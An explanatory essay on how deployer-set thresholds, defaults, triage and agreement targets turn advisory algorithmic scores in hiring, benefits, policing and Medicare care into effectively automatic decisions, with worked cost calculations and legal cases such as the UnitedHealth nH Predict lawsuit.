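# How advisory AI outputs become automatic decisions through the thresholds deployers set

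## What separates advice from a decision?

Many organisations use software to score, flag or rank people such as job applicants, borrowers, patients and benefit claimants. Developers often sell this software as decision support, meaning that a person weighs its assessment together with everything else they know about the case. But the organisation that buys the software also configures it, and some settings, most clearly a cut-off on a score, give the assessment the force of a decision.

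In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for trainee manager jobs. A hiring tool scores each one from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads all 1,000 files, each marked with its score, and chooses whom to interview. One applicant scores 55, probably because of a two-year gap in her work history. Her covering letter explains that she was looking after a parent, so the recruiter discounts the gap and invites her to an interview.

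The next year the recruiter has less time and reads only the files that score above 60. An applicant with the same history and the same score of 55 hears nothing. Nobody has rejected her, but nobody opens her file, and after a few weeks the chain fills its posts. The year after that, someone switches on a rule that makes the software send a rejection to everyone who scores below 60.

The model and its accuracy stay the same over the three years, so an audit of the scores alone would give the same result each time. Little changes for an applicant who scores 75, because the recruiter reads that file under all three arrangements. For an applicant who scores 55, the score is at first one consideration among several. It becomes the only one in the second year, when the recruiter stops reading those files, before the letters start going out in the third.

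### The parties and the terms

The *developer* is the organisation that builds the model or scoring product and supplies it to others. The *deployer*, here the supermarket chain, configures the product and uses it on real cases. The product generates an *advisory output*, which is a score, flag, ranking or recommendation that the developer intends a person, the *reviewer*, to weigh before deciding.

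The number 60 is a *threshold*, the value of a score at which the treatment of a case changes. A threshold can be fairly harmless, as when a deployer shows scores above 60 in green but still has the recruiter read everything. A *gate* is a threshold, default or filter that always or nearly always settles a case without a person judging it. Whether 60 is also a gate depends on what the deployer makes happen at that score.

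### Three ways advice becomes a gate

Advice most visibly becomes a decision through a coded rule. In *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International describes testing two recruitment platforms from the employer's side. One, Talenteria, had a feature called Screening Rules that let the employer set score ranges. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) lists the researchers' settings. A match score of 0 to 6 out of 10 would send a candidate to the reject folder, 6 to 9 to the interview folder and 9 to 10 to the offer folder. (It was unclear where a score of exactly 6 would go.) In an earlier round of the trial, the same CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 when submitted to ten identical legal jobs, so a cutoff of 6 could reject or advance the same person.

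Talenteria told Privacy International that employers should not use the product as the sole basis for hiring or rejection. This statement describes the product's *intended use*, the purpose and conditions for which the developer says it is suitable. The settings page still accepted the numbers the researchers entered.

A recruiter on that platform could still move a candidate from one folder to another by hand, which makes the feature similar to another kind of gate, a default that stands unless someone acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. An inattentive reviewer therefore holds up a case that needs approval but lets through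 one that is only subject to a veto.

A default can be hard to change even without a time limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Software can also make a default harder to change, for example through a *hard stop*, an alert that blocks an action until the user takes a further step, such as a phone call.

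Triage is the least conspicuous of the three, because individual outcomes may show no trace of it. The software sorts the cases and so determines which ones a person sees. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that passed through one developer, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separated "recommend" from "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were marked "do not recommend". The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to consider roughly a thousand of them further.

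Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. This assumes that employers went on to reject those applicants, which seems fair at such volumes. They also cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18 and 31% of the time. The same sort of ranking can therefore be advice when there are few applicants and, in effect, a decision when there are many. The display also varied among pymetrics clients. Some saw two categories, some saw red, yellow and green, and some saw five tiers.

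Triage can also change how people judge cases, even when they make every decision. Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) points out that an automated first stage may determine which official assesses a case, and that it shapes the type and quality of the judgment.

### Why a human signature does not settle it

Deployers commonly answer that a person signs off on every outcome. A distinction from Baum and Laux helps assess that answer. They call a human's role *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. They call it *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux think the usual phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop", obscure more than they reveal.

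In the supermarket's first year, the recruiter is constitutive for all 1,000 applicants. In the second, she is constitutive only for those who score above 60. For the rest she is corrective at best, because she can open the other folder but doesn't have to. In the third year, she can be corrective only if she is able to pull a file back before the rejection goes out.

A mandatory sign-off counts as constitutive on this account, however routine it has become. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is a necessary part of the process, so a human is in the loop, but that person oversees nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a corrective human who can actually monitor and intervene may protect people better than a constitutive one who rubber-stamps.

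Advice can become a decision even when reviewers are not lazy. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system failed to flag. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and that a deployer whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that it is. UK law refers to *meaningful human involvement*, which requires a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome before it takes effect. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in *Meaningful human involvement* that many employers wrongly believed they had such involvement.

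An employer might also reply that a person made the decision by setting the threshold at 60. This is partly right, since Baum and Laux recognise a form of corrective control that people exercise in advance by fixing the limits within which a system will operate. But such control applies to the process as a whole and cannot correct the outcome of an individual case, because whoever chose 60 knew nothing about the applicant with the gap in her work history.

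### An early step can be the last one

The signature argument also depends on there being one final decision for someone to sign, but hiring seldom works that way. Upturn (2018) described it as a series of smaller decisions that ends in an offer or a rejection.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how such sequences complicate Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which assumes a single decision. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The paper uses the term multi-stage profiling for processes in which automated and manual steps follow one another. It identifies five complications, all of which occur in the supermarket's second year.

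Selective automation is the complication that matters most to the applicant who scored 55. The recruiter reads hundreds of files with care, so the process includes plenty of human judgment, but none of it is applied to her file. Her score is final, although it is only a preliminary step for everyone above the threshold. A closely related complication is foreclosure, which means the recruiter can choose freely at the interview stage, but only among the people the filter let through.

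It is also unclear whether the decision was made when the score of 55 was calculated, when the threshold of 60 was chosen, or when the last post was filled. Nor is it clear whether an effect is significant because of what it might do to people or only because of what it did to this candidate, who might have failed the interview anyway. Finally, focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this problem was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever decides at the end.

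Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can draw clear and consistent rules from all this. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, are more willing to try, and would read "decision" broadly enough to include a recommendation that leads to a particular result. They concede that this reading seems to make the word "solely" superfluous.

The early step matters even more when a person faces it repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of applicants in the pymetrics data who applied to ten positions received "do not recommend" for all ten, more than chance would predict. In their simulations, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the outcomes had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

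### A working test

To tell whether an AI output was advice or a decision in a particular case, one can ask whether the outcome would have differed if the reviewer had disagreed, and whether the reviewer could have known enough to disagree.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the information needed to understand and evaluate what the system does), self-control and fitting intentions. The test keeps the first two, which depend mostly on how the deployer has arranged the work. *Don't blame me* (2026) notes that accounts of moral responsibility also typically require a causal condition and an epistemic one. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and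 a drone crash.

The supermarket's third year is an easy case. Nobody reviewed a score of 55 before the applicant was rejected, so nobody's disagreement could have changed the outcome. The second year shows why the test needs both questions. The recruiter could have invited the applicant if she disagreed with the 55, but she never opened the file, so she had no basis for disagreeing.

The UK Home Office's "visa streaming" tool is a harder case. Between 2015 and 2020, it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how two civil society organisations challenged its use. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool.

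The rating was probably advice about the visa, because an officer who disagreed with it could still grant or refuse the application. It is less clear whether officers had enough information to judge the rating independently. They gave high-risk applications more scrutiny and low-risk ones less, so the rating had already influenced how much they would find out. According to Palmiotto, applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to end in refusal. The rating seems to have been a decision about the level of scrutiny, unless officers could move an application to another level. These conclusions are tentative because the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

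The UK's settlement scheme for EU citizens used a system that assigned applications to caseworkers based on their skills and experience. The European Commission expects officials who receive an unsuitable file from such a case-management tool to redirect it. Where that is true, the tool's output is only advice. Palmiotto's counterexample is the emergency room, where a patient coded green instead of red can be harmed before anyone redirects them.

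Passing the test does not prove that the review worked. According to EDPS, staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but management wanted volume and many of them processed the notices without proper review. The scheme met both parts of the test, yet its results were close to automatic. In cases like this, it helps to check the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer decides against the advisory output. But a rate near zero could mean either that the model is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the cases.

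A gate isn't wrong in itself. No recruiter is going to read 2,404 applications closely for every vacancy, and checking a requirement such as a professional licence hardly takes judgment. ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that a score below a set threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter looks, and that employers can lawfully work this way under certain conditions. Some gates automate only approvals. For example, the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, allow automatic approval when the checks find nothing and require a national official to handle every other application.

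The problem is gates that nobody chose, tested or disclosed. The supermarket's second-year gate arose because a recruiter ran short of time, and no applicant knew about it. Even a gate that someone sets deliberately may not work as configured. When Privacy International set its cut-off at 6, all the test candidates for the technologist job scored below it. The software moved two who scored 2.83 to the reject folder but left others with the same score where they were.

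## What does the person who sets a threshold decide?

In the supermarket example, whoever chose 60 probably wanted to keep the number of files manageable. The choice also determined how many good applicants the chain would lose in order to avoid interviewing weak ones. Moving any threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases another, so the person who sets it judges, even if unknowingly, which mistake is worse.

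### The cost rule

Suppose a benefits office has a model that estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent. If the office acts against an honest claim, it makes a false positive error, which costs C_FP. If it leaves a fraudulent claim alone, it makes a false negative error, which costs C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving the claim alone is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

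(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule that also includes the costs of correct decisions. Besides money, the costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. Elkan also points out that it can be rational to act on something that is probably false, such as when a bank refuses a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

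If a false positive is as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 0.5, which standard learning methods assume unless someone changes it. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so one can also work backwards from a threshold to the ratio it implies. In the decision curves that *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes, a threshold of t means that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. If the supermarket's score were the percentage chance that an applicant would make a good manager, a cut-off of 60 would mean that a wasted interview was one and a half times as bad as missing a good manager, which a recruiter would probably not accept.

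People can rarely name an exact cost ratio, but they can often rule some out. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends judging models only over the range of cost ratios experts find plausible. If the benefits office thinks a missed fraud is between 4 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold should lie between 20% and about 5%.

The answer also depends on whose losses the office or the employer counts. A chain with 1,000 applicants loses little by rejecting one good candidate, but that candidate may lose a great deal.

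### Why a threshold for advice makes a bad gate

Suppose a flag only sends a claim to a reviewer, who always judges it correctly. If missing a fraud is 20 times as bad as wasting a review on an honest claim, the office should flag claims whose probability of fraud is above 1/21, or about 5%. (Counting the time spent reviewing correct flags as well would make the threshold 1/20.) The office then drops the reviewer and automatically refuses every flagged claim. If wrongly refusing an honest claim is as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold should now be 50%.

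For a claim with a 10% probability of fraud, the expected loss is 2 units if the office pays it without review, 0.9 if it sends it to the reviewer, and 18 if it refuses it outright. Flagging the claim for review is therefore worthwhile. If the office drops the reviewer but keeps the 5% threshold, it will refuse every claim with a fraud probability between 5% and 50%, all of which it should have paid by its own valuation.

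Real reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the honest ones alone (its specificity), so it flags 400 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones. A reviewer clears 70% of the honest claims they check, but also 10% of the fraudulent ones. The office refuses any flagged claim that the reviewer does not clear, including those nobody opens. Each wrongful refusal or missed fraud costs 20, and each review costs 1.

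| Arrangement | Honest claims refused | Fraudulent claims refused | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer opens every flag | 285 | 360 | 1,350 | 9,850 |
| Reviewer opens a fifth of flags | 817 | 392 | 270 | 18,770 |
| No reviewer | 950 | 400 | 0 | 21,000 |

The gate stops 40 frauds that the reviewer would have let through, saves 1,350 reviews and gives claimants a faster answer. But the office also refuses 665 more honest claims, about 17 for each extra fraud it stops. That could be worth it if a missed fraud were more than 17 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, or if each review cost more than about 9 units. At the costs in the table, though, the gate is more than twice as expensive as paying every claim unchecked, which would cost 10,000. Full review would cost slightly less than 10,000.

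The office could truthfully say that it employs a reviewer even if that reviewer opens a fifth of the flags and so prevents only 133 of those 665 wrongful refusals.

The right threshold depends on how well the review works. If the reviewer upholds 30% of false flags, each false flag causes an average loss of 7 units, 1 for the review and 6 for the risk of a wrongful refusal. The best threshold is then about 29%, after allowing for the true flags that the reviewer wrongly clears. It rises to about 47% if the same reviewer opens only a fifth of the flags. (This assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable at every score.) So an office that cuts its review team should raise the threshold when it does.

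Capacity often determines the threshold, as it did for the supermarket's recruiter. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adapts the cost-based threshold to a limit on how many cases an organisation can act on. This is a sensible way to decide which files a busy person reads first, but it doesn't justify refusing the people whose files that person never reaches.

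### The same score can mean different things

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. When a model is *calibrated*, about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out to be true, and likewise for other scores. Many scores only rank cases. A credit score of 620, for instance, is a position on a scale, not a probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities, and a model can rank cases well without providing them. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of model whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1 even when the ranking is right.

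A deployer with miscalibrated scores can recalibrate them or tune the threshold, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains. To tune the threshold, the deployer calculates the total loss from decisions at each possible threshold on a set of cases with known outcomes, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. Both methods need outcome data, which a deployer that has just bought a product may not have.

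Calibration can also fail when the model moves to a new population. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that are positive, here the share of claims that are fraudulent, which was 5% in the benefits example. Suppose another region uses the same model and threshold, but only 1% of its claims are fraudulent. Of 10,000 claims, the model flags 80 fraudulent ones and 990 honest ones. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but the chance that a flag is correct has fallen from 30% to 7%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical imaging tasks and found that changes in prevalence can spoil a model's calibration, its decision rule and the performance figures from development.

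If only prevalence differs, Elkan's method corrects the probabilities by multiplying the odds for each case by the new prevalence odds divided by the old. A claim that the model scores at 50% in the first region has only a 16% probability of fraud in the second. Without the correction, a gate properly set at 50% would refuse the claim.

Prevalence affects the best threshold for a raw measurement, such as a blood marker, but not for a correct probability, which already takes prevalence into account. This explains why some sources seem to disagree. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* puts the threshold on a probability and describes the best one as depending only on costs, while *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) puts it on a raw measurement and weights each cost by prevalence.

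A change in prevalence does not always raise the error rate much. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers with a threshold that let them answer only the roughly 80% of cases they were most confident about. Under moderate shifts, one system's error rate on those cases rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on one dataset and from 3.1% to 3.9% on another. Switching to a different model made a much larger difference, lowering the error rate on the first dataset from 20.5% to 7.9%. These results are reassuring for modest shifts, but they are weaker evidence about a gate meant to detect something rare.

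Deployers do not always check whether a tool works for the population they use it on. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes how Wisconsin courts used COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing before the state had validated it on Wisconsin's population, even though a report to the state had stressed the need to do so.

### Rejected cases leave no evidence

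A gate also removes much of the evidence about whether its threshold was right. When a reviewer clears a flagged claim, the office pays it and may later learn whether it was honest. If the gate refuses the claim instead, the office usually learns nothing more unless the claimant appeals, so it doesn't know which 950 of the 1,350 claims it refused were mistakes.

This is the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and policing. The supermarket has the same problem, because it will never find out whether the applicant who scored 55 would have been a good manager.

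Some of the 100 frauds that the model missed will be discovered, because the office paid those claims, but most of the wrongful refusals will stay hidden. Anyone who reviews the threshold based on the discovered errors will see reasons to make it stricter and few reasons to relax it.

Statistical methods can only partly make up for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine a model's average error across all applicants from data that lacks these outcomes. A method called *reject inference* predicts them from the outcomes of accepted applicants. This is risky if the people who made the earlier decisions knew things that the data leaves out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates this problem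 with judges. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that predicted outcomes can amplify existing biases, and that comparing groups only among accepted people is naive.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contains everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. But this requires experts who are still making decisions, and a gate replaces them. A more direct remedy is to pay a small random sample of flagged claims and follow them up, accepting that some will be fraudulent.

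### Who makes the choice

Whoever sets a threshold decides how many wrongful refusals are worth one prevented fraud. Data can show how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but not how to weigh them against each other. Mulligan and Bamberger call such trade-offs "paradigmatic questions of policy" and argue that public bodies should settle them through a policy process. According to them, US agencies that buy machine-learning systems mostly have no say in the confidence thresholds or the balance between false positives and false negatives. The vendor makes the choice instead, or whoever configures the product does, perhaps by leaving the default in place.

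They blame what they call a procurement mindset. Agencies buy these systems much as they buy other goods, under rules about price and fair competition, and US federal law exempts contracts from the public consultation that new regulations normally require. The problem may be widespread, because governments acquire most of their AI tools from outside vendors (Johnson, Eslami and colleagues, 2024).

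British police forces' use of facial recognition is an unusually clear example of a threshold as policy. The software searches a national database of custody photographs and returns possible matches above a set similarity score. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the results are only intelligence, and that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The chiefs reversed the change the following month.

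The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the threshold can affect results. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the database, and it returned no false matches for people who weren't. At 0.8, searches for people not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

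The forces had an argument for a low threshold under the cost rule, since a false match wastes little more than officers' time if they reliably discard wrong matches. But the laboratory did not test how well officers do this, and the 56% and 14% figures do not show how many of the lost results were correct. The forces also gained the leads, while the risk of a mistaken investigation fell on people whose photographs were in the database. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use.

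In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* announced plans for legislation and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

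## How does advice become an automatic decision without anyone announcing it?

Nobody chose the gate that appeared in the supermarket's second year. Gates arise the same way in real organisations, mostly for ordinary reasons. Staff have more cases than they can read, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, or managers reward agreement. Reviewers may not look at the record behind a score, or someone may use a score for a purpose it doesn't suit. The people who remember what the score was for also eventually leave.

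### More cases than anyone can read

The best evidence on volume comes from UK recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Typically, software gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written applications and skills tests. A hiring manager then looked at the scores on a dashboard and manually selected people for the next stage. Because of that manual step, most employers thought the tool only supported their decisions. From the evidence it saw, the ICO concluded that they were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

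The ICO illustrates this with an employer whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

This employer did well to give the manager both the training and the full answers, but she lacked time. Suppose she has ten hours for 400 candidates, 100 of them green. She could give every candidate 90 seconds. If she spends five minutes on each green candidate, she has 20 seconds left for each of the others.

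For the employer, this is a sensible way to spend ten hours, because the greens are the people it will probably hire. But the review can then catch only the candidates the tool overrated. Finding those it underrated would require a careful reading of the low scorers, who get the 20 seconds. For this reason the ICO wants human involvement to cover every candidate, including those with low scores.

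In earlier work on companies that build recruitment tools, the ICO noted that many did not design or market their products to make decisions. Some employers nevertheless automate rejections entirely. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported doing so.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator states that its findings do not come from an audit or investigation. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, which would probably make the problem more widespread than the report suggests, but they may also use automation unusually heavily. ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and that all of them committed to act on its recommendations.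 The pattern was therefore common among the employers the regulator dealt with, but how common it is across the country is unknown.

### More work to disagree than to agree

Even when a reviewer opens every case, one answer may take longer to give than the other. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International obtained some of the tool's training material after a year of freedom of information requests. The material mentions recommendations about EU Settlement Scheme cases, the conditions of immigration bail, and deportations.

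According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

When rejecting a recommendation takes a little more effort than accepting it, an official may accept some she thinks are wrong. In a hypothetical case, she has a seven-hour day and 40 recommendations to consider. Checking each one takes ten minutes, and rejecting one requires a written explanation that takes another ten. After checking all 40, she has 20 minutes left, enough to reject two. If she thinks eight are wrong, she must work an extra hour, hurry the checks or let some of the eight through, even though no manager has told her to agree with the software.

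The difference in time limits also favors acceptance. An official has longer to reverse a rejection of the software's recommendation than to reverse a hasty acceptance.

In 2024 the Home Office told the ICO, which was handling a dispute about disclosure, that staff can accept or reject each of IPIC's recommendations, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". This doesn't contradict Privacy International's account, because a department can set no target for acceptances and still make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it.

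The training material shows how officials are supposed to record their answers, not how they behave. Privacy International suspects that backlogs and casework targets lead them to rubber-stamp recommendations. This is plausible, but figures on how often officials override the tool would be much better evidence, and the group does not give any. Its August 2025 submission to the regulator, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, also covers a second tool, for electronic monitoring.

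Written reasons for rejecting advice can show managers where the software goes wrong, and they make it harder for an official to drop a case on a whim. An organisation could get both benefits without favouring either answer if it also asked for reasons for some acceptances.

### Targets for agreement

Managers can also reward agreement directly. The best-documented example comes from naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days they will spend in a nursing home.

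Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow each patient's progress during the stay. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator is unsure whether the stay still meets Medicare's coverage criteria, a physician known as a medical director decides.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the coordinators (STAT calls them case managers). In 2022, coordinators were to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

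The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. A coordinator could therefore give one patient five extra days if the other nine left a total of four days early. The 2023 figure also included short stays, such as those of patients who soon had to go back to hospital, so a patient who returned on day 3 of a projected 17 would free 14 days for the others.

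A margin of 1% is very narrow for a group that size. Suppose that the projections are right on average, that each of a coordinator's 27 patients has a projected stay of 17 days, and that actual stays vary around the projection with a standard deviation of 5 days. The 27 patients have 459 projected days between them, so the target allows fewer than 5 extra. But the total will vary by about 26 days through luck alone. A coordinator who made every decision correctly would still miss the target with about 43% of such groups. (The 27 patients and the 17 days come from one case manager's desk in the STAT reporting. The standard deviation is an assumption.)

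Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give staff an incentive to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it.

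Luck would even out over tens of thousands of patients, so a company-wide figure could be a reasonable way to notice that something had changed. It is much harder to defend as a goal for one employee, but the documents included it among an individual case manager's goals for 2023.

The target applied to the coordinators, who could say yes without asking anyone, rather than to refusals themselves. A coordinator who worries about her numbers has a reason to pass the medical director a doubtful case that she might otherwise have approved for a few more days. Everyone keeps the same formal powers, but fewer patients get an easy approval.

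The algorithm also affected when coordinators reviewed whether a stay was still necessary. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule these reviews, but says they set the dates using their own clinical judgment. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time the reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the projected date.

### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has settled

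Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion to depart from the algorithm. In reply, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) maintains that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually, without relying on nH Predict.

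No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on much the same question as this section, which is whether a person made the decisions or only appeared to.

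A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, but not the tool's source code. The judge expressly left open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage.

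The same order cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, for the finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and its algorithm at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, since stricter reviewers alone could have raised the denial rate.

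The 90% error rate that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict needs even more caution. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs based it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by their own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases or determined relatives, so we can infer little from the figure about the other 99.8%. The low appeal rate does suggest that denials almost always stood, because almost nobody challenged them.

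Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

### Deciding without the record

A reviewer who sees only a score has no other information to check it against. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, the recruiter reads every candidate's answers and can also consult other material, such as CVs. Without the answers and other material, she could still overrule the software, but she would be guessing.

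Some software hides the record from the reviewer, but perhaps more often the reviewer has access to the record and does not read it. In 2021, naviHealth staff complained that a physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. Two of the cases they raised involved patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its reviewers to read every document.

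If the supervisor was right, the physician at the end of the process was qualified and had full authority and access to the file, but was in no position to find a good reason to disagree with the algorithm. A patient's pain or slow progress in physical therapy would have appeared in the coordinators' notes.

Plaintiffs suing another insurer, Cigna, make a more extreme allegation. According to Potter, they say a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the allegation is true, the doctors signed the denials without reviewing the claims, since nobody can open a medical file in a second. Cigna is contesting the case.

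Patients may not see the record either. Christine Huberty, a lawyer in Wisconsin who represents Medicare patients for free, told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth responded that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself. This affects the quality of the decision as well as its fairness. A family that doesn't know the algorithm predicted 17 days has no reason to mention that the patient lives alone up a flight of stairs, and the reviewer may never find out.

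### A number borrowed from another job

The benefits office in the previous section kept a threshold meant for review but used it to refuse claims. Critics accuse NaviHealth of similarly repurposing an estimate meant for planning.

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a way to anticipate when a patient will leave and what they will need at home, so that staff can order equipment or arrange care in time. An average is adequate for that purpose, because if the patient stays four days longer than expected, someone can reschedule a delivery.

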